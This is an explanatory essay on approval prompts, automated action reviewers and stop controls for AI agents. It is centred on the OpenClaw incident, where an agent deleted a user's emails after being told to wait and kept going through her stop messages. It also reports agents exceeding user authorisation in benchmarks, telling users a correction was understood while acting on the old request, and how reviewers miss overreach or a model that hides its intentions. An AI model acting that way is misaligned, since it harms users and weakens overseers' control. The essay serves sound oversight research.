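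When participants accepted a wrong answer, however, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The checklist may have caused this, because the researchers filled it in by hand from the agent's own log. If the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the participant saw a green tick beside it. A summary based on the agent's own account can therefore repeat the agent's mistake and make it more convincing. But in the study by Hossain and colleagues, where the summaries were correct, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log.

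### Passing tests and silent defects

A line such as "all tests passed" can have the same effect as a green tick. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people with at least basic Python skills. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that the automatic checks caught in another two, and contained a silent defect, an error that the checks missed, in the remaining two. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

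In the first round, participants found and fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%). After seeing how their first three solutions had done, they fixed 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second round. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix a defect (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking of their own, but these checks often could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Across all the tasks, participants tested something relevant to the requirements in 40 cases, produced evidence of the defect in 35 and recognised what it meant in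 30.

Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Repairing a defect also takes time, so this difference does not show that slower inspection would catch more. A visible failure may have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The latter result comes from only six people.

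The tasks were short and artificial, and participants fixed between 8% and 75% of the defects depending on the task, so the overall rates are weak evidence about programmers in general. The confidence of people who had missed something is more relevant to approval requests. A request that shows the tests passed should also show which requirements they covered. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest pointing out untested requirements, though they have not tried it. For the billing code, a note that no test included a refund would have shown the participant where to look.

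### Approving a command, a plan, a change or a boundary crossing

Designers also choose what a person approves. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* compares approval practices in 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen ask for approval while the agent is running, and most of those ask about one command or tool call at a time. These requests also give the user the least information. Many show only the raw command, and some just ask whether to allow the action. The more detailed requests are mainly for less common kinds of approval, such as approving a whole plan or a set of file changes.

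A product can also let the agent work freely in a sandbox and ask for approval only when an action would affect something outside it. In the invoice case, the four choices would give the user quite different chances of noticing the problem.

| What the user approves | What she would see | What she would not see |
|---|---|---|
| Each command | Separate requests to read the invoices, write report.csv and send it | How the three requests together break her restriction |
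| The whole plan | "Reconcile the invoices, calculate totals, send the totals" | The agent's change of course after it reads the vendor's note |
| The visible change | A new file full of invoice rows | That the agent will send the file, unless the display mentions it |
| Only what leaves the sandbox | A request to send report.csv to the auditor | Everything the agent did to make the file |

An approval prompt can also show a command without showing what it will do. Programmers use "cargo build" to turn source code into a working program. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes how a malicious downloaded component could make the build read the user's private login key and change her settings, while the prompt showed her an ordinary build command. Of the 290 reports analyzed in the paper, 31 involved prompts that did not tell the user what a command would do. Asking for approval of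 every command also causes approval fatigue.

Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single prompts, but an agent makes many of its choices after the user has approved the plan, when it meets something unexpected. Nobody reviewing a plan for the aquarium task could have known that the agent would fail to find the youth price. One remedy is to ask again during the task. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment whose 48 participants preferred confirming at points during a task to confirming once at the end. Devin, a coding agent, asks its user to approve the plan at the start and the resulting code at the end.

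A user who approves a visible change sees what the agent has produced, usually as a list of the lines it has added and removed. The list leaves out actions that don't alter a file, such as reading a password or sending a message. It may also leave out changes to some files, because version control, the software programmers use to track changes, covers only selected files within a project, and people often exclude the sensitive ones. Yet 42% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* involved harm outside the project. The paper therefore proposes a file system that holds back every change the agent makes, wherever the file is, until the user has reviewed it. The system also asks the user before the agent reads a sensitive file, because reading a secret cannot be undone. Even with a complete list of changes, the user may not understand them, as with the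 billing error, which was visible in the code.

Asking for approval only when an agent tries to act outside its sandbox reduces the number of requests. The survey of 21 products cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Code's sandbox cut prompts by 84%. But the user sees nothing that happens inside the sandbox, where the agent can still delete the project's files or misuse any password stored there. A sandbox can also be so strict that legitimate programs fail inside it. Many products then offer to run the program again outside, and some users switch the sandbox off after repeated offers.

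These weaknesses suggest combining the methods, though none of these studies tested a combination. The user could approve a plan, let the agent work in a sandbox, and then review each action that would take effect outside it. She would get few requests, and each would show her original instruction and the history of whatever the agent is about to send, which the invoice prompt left out.

### Choosing the facts and the possible answers

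The history of a long task will not fit in an approval request, so the system has to select what to show. The simplest method is to label each action by its type. Yan built software that reads each tool's description and sorts the tool into plain categories, such as sending information or deleting something. These labels help people who cannot tell what a tool does from its technical name. But the software does not examine the details of each call, so the label on the invoice request would be the same whether report.csv contained totals or raw rows.

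*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to find the decisions a user should check. If an agent analysing data drops incomplete records, for example, the choice may be reasonable, but it changes which people the results describe. In this system, ordinary software groups the record of the agent's work into linked pieces of evidence. An AI model then picks out the important decisions and points the user to the evidence for each.

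Sun and colleagues tested this on 100 real coding sessions in which a user had later objected to something the agent did. Each model received only the part of the session before the objection and had to identify the decision that prompted it. With the organised evidence, eight models scored between 0.28 and 0.52 out of 1. Most did better than with the raw record, but they still missed many of the decisions that mattered to users. A request built this way could direct an approver's attention to the wrong part of the work, so she also needs access to the full record.

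The answers a request offers matter too. Several participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to propose an alternative instead of accepting or rejecting the agent's suggestion. Salerno and colleagues recommend that products distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. If the invoice user presses "refuse", the agent might rename the file and ask again, or it might give up on the audit. If she could type a short reply, she could tell it to remove the rows and send the totals.

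## Automated reviewers that approve actions in place of people

People cannot spend half a minute judging each of several hundred shell commands. In 2026, three makers of coding agents handed most of this work to automated reviewers. Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code in March, and OpenAI introduced Auto-review for Codex in April. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, introduced its own Auto-review in June.

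### How auto mode decides

Many actions never reach auto mode's reviewer. Claude Code checks each action in a fixed order, which Anthropic sets out in its current documentation, and the first step that applies decides what happens:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. It sets aside broad allow-rules, such as one that approves every Python command, because they would let the most damaging commands skip the reviewer.
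2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder. Anthropic's reason for allowing the edits is that the user can review them later through version control. Edits to some sensitive files, such as Claude Code's own settings, still go to the reviewer.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the reviewer, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

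The reviewer has to work out what an action would do and whether the user authorised it. Anthropic instructs it to judge an action by its effect, not its wording, so if the agent writes a program to a file and then runs the file, the reviewer should assess the program. It should also treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

Anthropic illustrates this with cases from its internal incident log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code project), and the agent started deleting branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on her own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's.

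The reviewer reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. It does not read the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to approve an action. It also does not read what the tools return, so hostile text in a file or web page cannot reach it directly. But without those outputs, if the agent uses a job number the user never mentioned, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

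Users can also give the reviewer instructions in the conversation. If a user writes "don't push", meaning that the agent should not upload its changes to the shared project, the reviewer blocks uploads until the user lifts the restriction. But Claude Code does not store the restriction as a rule. The reviewer rereads the conversation at each check, so the restriction can be lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message. Anthropic therefore recommends a written rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

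A user has to be more specific when permitting an action than when restricting one. For example, "you can force-push" does not authorise the agent to replace a project's shared history with its own version unless the user also names the branch. Each permission normally covers one action. Some actions stay blocked whatever the user writes, and to carry them out she must leave auto mode or run the command herself.

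### What happens after a refusal

The agent usually deals with a refusal by itself. It receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. The user gets a notification and can open a list of recent refusals, where she can let the agent retry an action. Auto mode pauses and starts asking for her approval again only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, and she cannot change these limits. It resumes once she approves the action in the prompt.

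Claude Code therefore asks the user mostly because of a run of refusals, not because any one action is serious. A dangerous action that the reviewer wrongly approves does not count towards either limit. An overeager agent might try three versions of the same dangerous action. If the reviewer had a 17% chance of missing each one, the rate Anthropic measured in March, and the misses were independent, one version would get through about 43% of the time before Claude Code asked the user. The real figure should be lower, because the agent is instructed not to try variants like this and a reviewer that blocks the first version will probably block the others.

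Unattended runs may have nobody to ask. In March, Anthropic ended such a run if it reached one of the limits. Claude Code now refuses the action and lets the agent continue with the rest of its work.

When Claude Code recognises a command that would delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory, it bypasses the automated reviewer and asks the user directly in the terminal. If the user does not respond within two minutes, it refuses the command, so a user who is away does not lose the files.

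### What auto mode catches and misses

In Anthropic's March tests, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 and missed about nine of 52 overreaching ones (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic drew the 52 from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

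These error rates reflect Anthropic's choice to accept more missed overreaching actions in exchange for fewer mistaken refusals. The reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, then reasons step by step only about the actions it flagged. The quick check alone missed just 6.6% of the overreaching actions, but it blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Over 500 harmless actions, an agent would run into about 42 mistaken refusals with the quick check alone and about two with both stages.

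In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user might have said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the reviewer took this to cover a force-push. In other cases, it treated approval of an earlier, similar action as approval of the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Similarly, a reviewer could recognise that an action would permanently delete the mailbox owner's receipts and still read her request to clear out the newsletters as consent.

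In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an early independent test of this weakness, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the reach of the action or its risk was not. Auto mode failed to stop 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked, partly because edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all actions that changed something, skip the reviewer. Among the actions the reviewer did assess, it missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and stopped 31.9% of the harmless ones.

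Ji and colleagues see no contradiction with Anthropic's 17%, because they wrote their tasks to be ambiguous and most ordinary requests are clearer. They also tested the version available in April. But people often give agents vague instructions, and the two results suggest that the miss rate depends heavily on how precisely users say what they want.

The reviewer can also misjudge what a command will do. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a common clean-up command that removes temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another, because each project defines "clean" for itself. They built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. The damage occurred in 71.6% of the tasks with no reviewer and in 62.7% with auto mode. On a more varied set of 682 tasks, the figures were 19.7% and 14.8%. The tests used another company's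 model in place of Anthropic's reviewing model, so they did not measure auto mode as Anthropic ships it.

A stricter reviewer would not solve this problem. Wu and colleagues tested their own reviewer, which judged from the conversation and the command. It stopped more of the damage but also blocked 61.8% of harmless tasks that looked identical to the damaging ones. Their alternative, Caper, first runs the command in a sandbox without network access and gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. If the reviewer refuses, Caper restores the earlier state. When Caper replaced the built-in reviewer in Claude Code, damage in the 102 tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, and Caper mistakenly blocked 2.0% of the harmless counterparts. The method works only for effects that stay inside the sandbox, because actions such as sending an email cannot be undone. Anthropic has adopted a narrow form of the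 same idea in Claude Code, which checks for unsaved changes before a command that could discard them and tells the reviewer whether there are any.

Anthropic's August comparison of flagged sessions is closer to everyday use. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap held at every level of severity, but the comparison supports weaker conclusions than it may appear to.

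Users chose their own mode, and Anthropic does not report how often it flagged sessions in each mode. If it had flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions but three in 1,000 auto mode sessions, the same percentages would mean 6.3 seriously harmful sessions per 100,000 with manual approval and 7.2 with auto mode. But an auto mode session may contain more work. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. A comparison of harm per action could therefore favour auto mode more than a comparison per session.

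Attackers can mislead automated reviewers, although in an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode.

### OpenAI's and Cursor's reviewers

OpenAI's reviewer has fewer actions to check because Codex works in a sandbox by default. The agent can read files, edit those in an approved folder and run local commands without approval. Before Auto-review, a person had to approve nearly every action that reached beyond the sandbox. A separate Codex agent now decides whether to allow these actions, based on what the user wants, the security policy and the likely effect. Trębacz and colleagues separate the two roles because the main agent is trained to finish the task and may come to treat approval as an obstacle.

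A snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use illustrates the result. The agent took 9,280 of these inside the sandbox, where nobody reviewed them. The reviewer assessed the other 720, approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three, it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have required 720 prompts instead of three.

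The snapshot does not show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. In a separate test on invented cases of overreach, including unintended data transfers and irreversible operations, the reviewer refused 90.3%. If it did as well in real use and all seven refusals in the snapshot were correct, it probably missed about one dangerous action. The snapshot would show the same counts if the reviewer caught only a fifth of dangerous actions and missed about 28.

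Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee of security. They say it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions. For example, an agent may be able to delete the project's own files without making a request.

Cursor's reviewer is a small model that can open files before it decides. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that a command to run a Python script may be safe or unsafe depending on the script. Opening files should help with the hidden effects that Wu and colleagues describe, at least where the reviewer can read the code. Cursor also runs the same test case repeatedly, because a reviewer that allows an action six times and blocks it four times probably has unclear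 instructions.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review | Cursor Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What mostly skips the reviewer | File reading and edits inside the project | Everything inside the sandbox | Actions that a rule or the sandbox already covers |
| Refusals | 0.4% of harmless actions (March) | About 1% of reviewed actions | About 4% of reviewed actions |
| Overreaching actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of invented cases | Not reported |
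| How often a person gets a request | After 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session | 3 times in 10,000 actions | At least once in about 7% of chats |

The rows are not a ranking of the products, because each company tested its reviewer on different actions and sends it a different share of the agent's work.

### From an option to the default

In March, Anthropic presented auto mode mainly as a safer choice for people who were already skipping every prompt. By August it was the default on three of Claude Code's plans, and in late October Anthropic began extending it to most of its other Claude apps on those plans. Enterprise sessions started in Manual mode at first, but according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by November 12. Manual mode is still the default for unattended runs, for agents that developers build with Anthropic's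 toolkit, and for organisations with a special configuration for US health-privacy law. Cursor has also made its reviewer the default for new users.

The interface encourages people who still use manual approval to switch to auto mode. In Manual mode, a prompt for a shell command can now include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves the command and ends most later prompts. The approval screen for a plan also offers auto mode.

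### Whether delegated approval is still human oversight

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts AI-assisted oversight as part of human oversight, because people cannot approve every step in a long chain of actions. But it also calls for people to decide at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly leaves low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy and reserves human oversight for irreversible, novel or high-impact actions.

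The best argument for automated reviewers is that they leave people with fewer requests to judge. A person who answers three requests a day can give each one time that she could not give to each of 720. In Anthropic's experiment, people answering a stream of prompts caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that prompts stay meaningful when designers reserve them for consequential actions. It adds that the right number of prompts is unsettled, since with too few, a person may learn about an action only after an irreversible step.

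Some customers Vorwerck interviewed use the saved attention this way. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving car company, runs several sessions in auto mode at once but personally checks comments on colleagues' code before Claude sends them. A cloud engineer at the software company Gusto approves each action by hand when he works on live systems. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose to feature these satisfied customers, so their accounts show that the arrangement can work but not that it usually does.

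All three also had to decide for themselves where a person was needed. Auto mode refuses actions that look dangerous, lets the agent try something else, and involves the user when that keeps failing. It does not normally bring the most serious actions to her. If she wants the final say on every upload to a shared project, she has to write a rule that requires an approval prompt. The rule matches the wording of a command, so she must also anticipate how the agent will phrase it.

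The argument against delegated approval is that it moves judgement from the user to the vendor. Anthropic writes the fixed instructions on how the reviewer interprets consent, although users can add their own exceptions and prohibitions. It also chose how to balance wrong approvals against wrong refusals, and how many refusals can occur before a person is told of a problem. Anthropic acknowledged in March that, for someone who had been checking every action carefully, using the reviewer would mean "trading your own judgment for a classifier". A vendor has good reasons to want an accurate reviewer, but it also benefits when its agent works for longer without stopping.

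Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions. This saves time, but it gives the user fewer chances to say what she means, and the reviewer's typical mistake is to misread her intent.

Users can remain responsible for judgements that a vendor's software makes for them. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compares Cursor's terms of service with its documentation. The terms make the user responsible for evaluating the agent's suggestions, and for all the consequences if she lets code run without review. Yet Cursor sells a separate product that evaluates proposed code changes and records the result as an approval. Farrag and Saber accept that there may be no legal contradiction, because a person can delegate a task and remain answerable for it. They are concerned that the record looks the same whether a person or the software made the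 judgement, so nobody can later use it to check whether the user evaluated anything.

Delegation may also leave people less able to judge the requests that do reach them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more an automated industrial system does, the more its operators lose the skills and the awareness of the situation they need when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply her argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. A user who has not looked at a session for five hours may understand very little of the prompt that follows the third refusal. Mitchell and colleagues suggest regular practice without AI and planted errors to test whether people are still paying attention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that organisations could reserve some decisions for people, partly to maintain their skills.

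Both cases are persuasive, because a reviewer can make an agent safer without giving its principal more oversight. In Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's terms, the vendor is an enabler that narrows a control gap by lowering the risk, which is part of its duty whether or not anyone is watching the agent. The principal oversees the agent through the decisions she still makes, such as which rules to write, which limits to state and which actions to check by hand. The manager at Garner Health oversees his agent in this way, although he approves few of its actions. A new user who dismissed the notice about auto mode and has never seen its rules mostly relies on Anthropic's judgement. The list of recent refusals will do little to change that, because it leaves out the actions that the reviewer wrongly approved.

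## The OpenClaw inbox deletion and the ability to stop a running agent

The less often an agent asks for approval, the more its principal depends on being able to stop it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, could not stop an OpenClaw agent that was deleting emails from her inbox. OpenClaw is an open-source program that people install on their own computers and instruct through chat apps. Yue ran it on a Mac mini and messaged it from her phone. Almost everything on record about the incident comes from her posts and screenshots, some of which Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog.

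### Three minutes of messages

Yue had spent weeks testing the agent on what she called a toy inbox, a small one where it made suggestions and waited for her answer. She then gave it her real inbox. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old mail from some of her other accounts when she asked it to go through this one as well. She wanted suggestions about which messages to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to".

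The agent started deleting emails, and Yue's screenshot shows it posting the commands it was running. One had the comment "Nuclear option" and a plan to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. She then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on, and one of its comments was about looping until it had cleared everything old. Yue ran to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb". IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a later message in which she told the agent that she couldn't get it to stop until she had killed all the processes on the computer.

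Accounts of the damage differ. In its reply to that message, which appears in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent said it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that about a week later the researcher Kate Crawford told an audience at Mobile World Congress that the agent had deleted Yue's entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails. None of these accounts cites the mail service's records.

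Yue blames compaction for the loss of her instruction to wait. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and everything the agent reads counts towards the limit, including each list of emails it retrieves. When the conversation gets too long, the software compacts it by replacing the older part with a summary. Yue says her real inbox, unlike the toy inbox, was big enough to trigger this. If the summary kept the task of sorting the inbox but left out the instruction to wait, the agent would have carried on as though she had never given it.

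Yue's explanation is plausible, and Anthropic warns that Claude Code can lose a user's restriction in the same way, but confirming it would require seeing the summary itself. The agent's reply began "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," which seems to contradict her explanation but is weak evidence either way. Yue's message had just described emails deleted without her approval, and a model can write a confession from such a message whether or not it still had the instruction when it acted. Compaction also doesn't explain well why the stop messages failed, since they were the newest text in the conversation.

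### An instruction to ask and a gate in the software

Yue's approval gate was a one-sentence instruction to the model, so it worked only while the instruction was in the model's context and the model followed it. A gate in the surrounding software, like the approval prompts in Claude Code's Manual mode, applies regardless of what is in the model's context.

OpenClaw already had such a gate. *Exec approvals* (2026), a page of OpenClaw's documentation from January, compares it to a safety interlock. The software runs a command only if the general policy and a list of permitted programs both allow it, and the user approves it where the settings require approval. If a command needs approval and the software cannot reach anyone, it refuses by default. OpenClaw's later documentation adds that the computer running the command enforces the approval, and that in some chat apps the user can answer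 with a reaction such as a tick or a cross.

Yue does not mention in her posts whether she had this gate switched on. Even if she had, it might not have saved the emails. The agent was using a command-line mail tool that could both search the inbox and change it, so an entry that permitted the whole tool would have allowed deletions as well as searches. Read-only access, like that of the tools OpenAI's dots use for background research, would have been safer, and it would have been enough for suggesting what to delete. The agent then could not have deleted anything, even if it forgot her instruction.

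A restriction of that kind would have worked the same way on an inbox of any size. An instruction is harder to test, because it may work on a small job and fail on a large one for reasons that don't arise in the small one. Yue called her confidence a "rookie mistake" and attributed it to weeks of success with the toy inbox. The agent told her it had since written a hard rule into its memory that it must show the plan, get explicit approval, and then act. That rule might survive compaction better than a remark in a conversation, but it still depends on the model reading and following it.

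Software cannot enforce every limit on an agent, though, so some will continue to exist only as instructions. Software can easily let an agent read messages but not delete them, but following "delete the newsletters and leave anything that matters" depends on what the messages mean.

### How often agents exceed their instructions

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) measured how well agents keep to limits of that sort. The researchers, from Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and UNC-Chapel Hill, started with 44 documented cases in which an agent did more than its user had authorised. They turned these into tasks and varied the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent, producing 286 tasks in fields from travel to healthcare.

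Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it and a list of specific actions the user did not authorise. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. During one run, the agent used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, then reported the correct fix. Zhang and colleagues scored this as both a completed task and a breach of authority.

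The researchers deliberately left the unauthorised actions unblocked and made sure the agent could finish the task without them. A simulated user was available throughout and refused any unauthorised action the agent proposed, but never spoke first. Four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, attempted every task once in each of three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs.

The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and framework. More reasoning made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high). On matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions planted in the material they read (17.6%). They were about as likely to overstep when the action did no direct harm as when it did.

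Zhang and colleagues claim more than their design supports when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one of them. The tasks are based on known failures and each contains something that encourages the agent to overstep, so the rate for ordinary requests is probably lower. However, the judges looked only for the actions on each task's list and would have missed any other breach. The runs also lasted five minutes at most, too short to test what happens to an instruction over a very long conversation like Yue's.

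Agents that consulted the simulated user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The gap remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, framework, reasoning effort and field. But the agents chose whether to ask, and they may have asked on tasks where the limit was easier to see. The simulated user would have refused every unauthorised action put to it, so agents that asked and still overstepped must have asked about something else or gone ahead after being refused.

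### Why the stop messages did not stop the agent

OpenClaw users could stop a run from a phone by sending "/stop" or one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. Ordinary software checked each incoming message against this list before the model saw it, and halted the run only if the entire message matched an entry. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change from around the time of the incident, shows both the original list and its replacement. The table applies the two versions of the rule to what Yue wrote.

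| Time | Yue's message | Would it have matched the original list? | Does it match the list after the February changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 pm | A question about what the agent was doing | No | No |
| 6:01 pm | "Do not do that" | No | Yes |
| 6:02 pm | "Stop don't do anything" | No | Yes |
| 6:03 pm | "STOP OPENCLAW" | No | Yes |

The code change added fourteen phrases and made the software ignore punctuation at the end of a message. Under the old rule, even "stop!" would apparently have failed because of the exclamation mark. The release notes for version 2026.2.24-beta.1, from OpenClaw (2026), list "do not do that" and stop words in several other languages among the additions. They do not mention Yue, but the developers very likely drew on her wording.

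A message that matched nothing went to the model as ordinary conversation and probably arrived too late. In January, OpenClaw's documentation described a default setting called "collect", which held messages that arrived during a run and delivered them together once the run had ended. If Yue was using that default, the model received none of her four messages while it was deleting her mail. Delayed delivery is a more likely explanation than the one in press accounts, which describe an agent that ignored her. If delivery was delayed, a more obedient model would have done no better.

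Yue could have stopped the agent from the chat box in two ways. She could ask the model to stop, which works only if the model reads the request and complies, or she could trigger the control that halts the run without involving the model. The exact wording of her message determined which one happened. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, she seems to have had the causal power to stop the agent but not the epistemic access, because she didn't know which words would work. People in a hurry add words and exclamation marks, and a control that fails when they do gives an ordinary user little chance of stopping the agent, whatever blame Yue accepts for trusting it with her real inbox.

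OpenClaw has since changed how it handles ordinary messages too. By default, it now passes them into the run in progress, which it calls steering. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, this does not interrupt an operation already under way. Suppose the agent has requested twenty deletions, to be carried out one after another, and a message arrives during the third. The third finishes, the software skips the remaining seventeen, and the model receives the message before its next step. If the agent requested the deletions in parallel, all twenty go ahead. The same documentation warns that a stop request in natural language does not confirm that anything has stopped, whereas the stop commands take a separate route and report the actual outcome.

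OpenClaw still uses a fixed list of phrases to stop a run from chat. Its *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists twenty in English, and "wait" is no longer one of them. "Stop deleting my emails" isn't on the list either, so the software would treat it as guidance for the model instead of stopping the run. With a large button marked "Stop", users have less to remember. OpenClaw has one in its browser interface, but Yue was using a chat app on a phone.

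If a stop control is easy to trigger, the wrong person may trigger it. In March 2026, GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-8m9v-xpgf-g99m* (2026) recorded a flaw that let people without authorisation trigger OpenClaw's stop phrases. A stranger who can halt someone's agent does less damage than one who can direct it, but could still interrupt it halfway through a payment or a round of invitations. The software therefore has to check who sent the stop phrase, quickly enough that the owner isn't kept waiting.

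### What a clean stop requires

A stop control also has to reach everything the agent has started. An agent may hand parts of a task to sub-agents, leave a command running in the background or schedule a job for later, and these can outlast the conversation that created them. An earlier change by OpenClaw made "/stop" also halt sub-agents and report how many it had stopped. The user can compare that number with what she thought was running.

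Stopping background commands remains a gap. OpenClaw's documentation advises users to ask the agent to run a kill command, so they again rely on the model to read a request and act on it. Claude Code also has a separate control for background work. Anthropic's documentation lists one key combination for cancelling the current response and another for killing all background sub-agents, which the user must press twice within three seconds. The second press guards against accidents, but someone in Yue's position would need to know that the separate combination exists.

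Killing every process on the computer, as Yue did, is cruder but more complete. It still does not stop requests that the mail service has already accepted, or a copy of the agent running elsewhere. Cutting off the agent's access at the mail service would also stop a copy that uses the same credentials, so doing this matters more for an agent that runs in several places.

Stopping an agent quickly can leave a task half finished. Suppose an agent moves a message from one account to another by copying it and then deleting the original. If it is stopped between the two steps, the owner has a duplicate. If it deletes the original first, stopping it between the steps loses the message. A designer can reduce this risk by putting the steps in the safer order, or by grouping them into a transaction, which a database either completes or cancels as a whole.

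The size of each operation also affects how well a stop works. If the agent trashes 400 messages with 400 separate commands, the software can let the current one finish and refuse the rest, so at most one more message is trashed after the stop. If the agent writes a single command that loops through all 400, the software can either wait for the loop to end, by which time every message has been trashed, or kill it partway and leave the owner to find out how far it got. Yue's agent was writing comments about loops. A developer could require an agent to break destructive work into small steps with a check between them, though this would slow it down.

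After an agent is stopped, its owner needs to know what it did and what it left unfinished. Yue would have wanted a list of the messages the agent had trashed and archived. She would also have wanted to know whether it had finished with her other accounts, since killing every process ended that work too. OpenClaw gives the model some of this information. When it skips an operation to deliver a message, it records that the operation did not run, so that the model won't assume it did. The owner needs the same information in a form she can read.

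Resuming also requires the right instructions. If Yue had restarted her agent from the compacted conversation, it would have had a record of the half-finished clear-out but might still have lacked the instruction to wait for her. A stopped agent should stay stopped until its principal has seen the instructions it would follow. None of this helps when a deletion finishes within seconds, before anyone can stop it.

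### Interruptions that change the task

Researchers have mostly tested how agents handle a change of plan rather than an order to stop. *When Users Change Their Mind*, the benchmark of mid-task changes, tests six models from 2025 on 165 tasks in working copies of websites, such as an online shop and a map service. When the user added a requirement, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 50% of the tasks within ten further actions and 55% within thirty. The weakest, Mistral Large 3, reached about 23%. The models did most of their adapting in the first ten actions or so.

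In one of the map tasks, the user asks whether it is quicker to walk or drive to a university, then says while the agent is working that the journey should start from Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent may acknowledge the message, but it leaves the old starting point in the form and answers from the old route. In the successful run, it changes the form and has the site recalculate the route before answering. An agent can therefore tell its user that it has understood a correction while continuing to act on the original request.

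The scores do not isolate the effect of interruption, because the comparison runs never received the new information and so nearly always failed when the user's correction changed the right answer. A fairer comparison would give the agent the complete request from the start. Some failures would presumably remain, because the tasks are difficult even without interruptions. Newer models may also do better.

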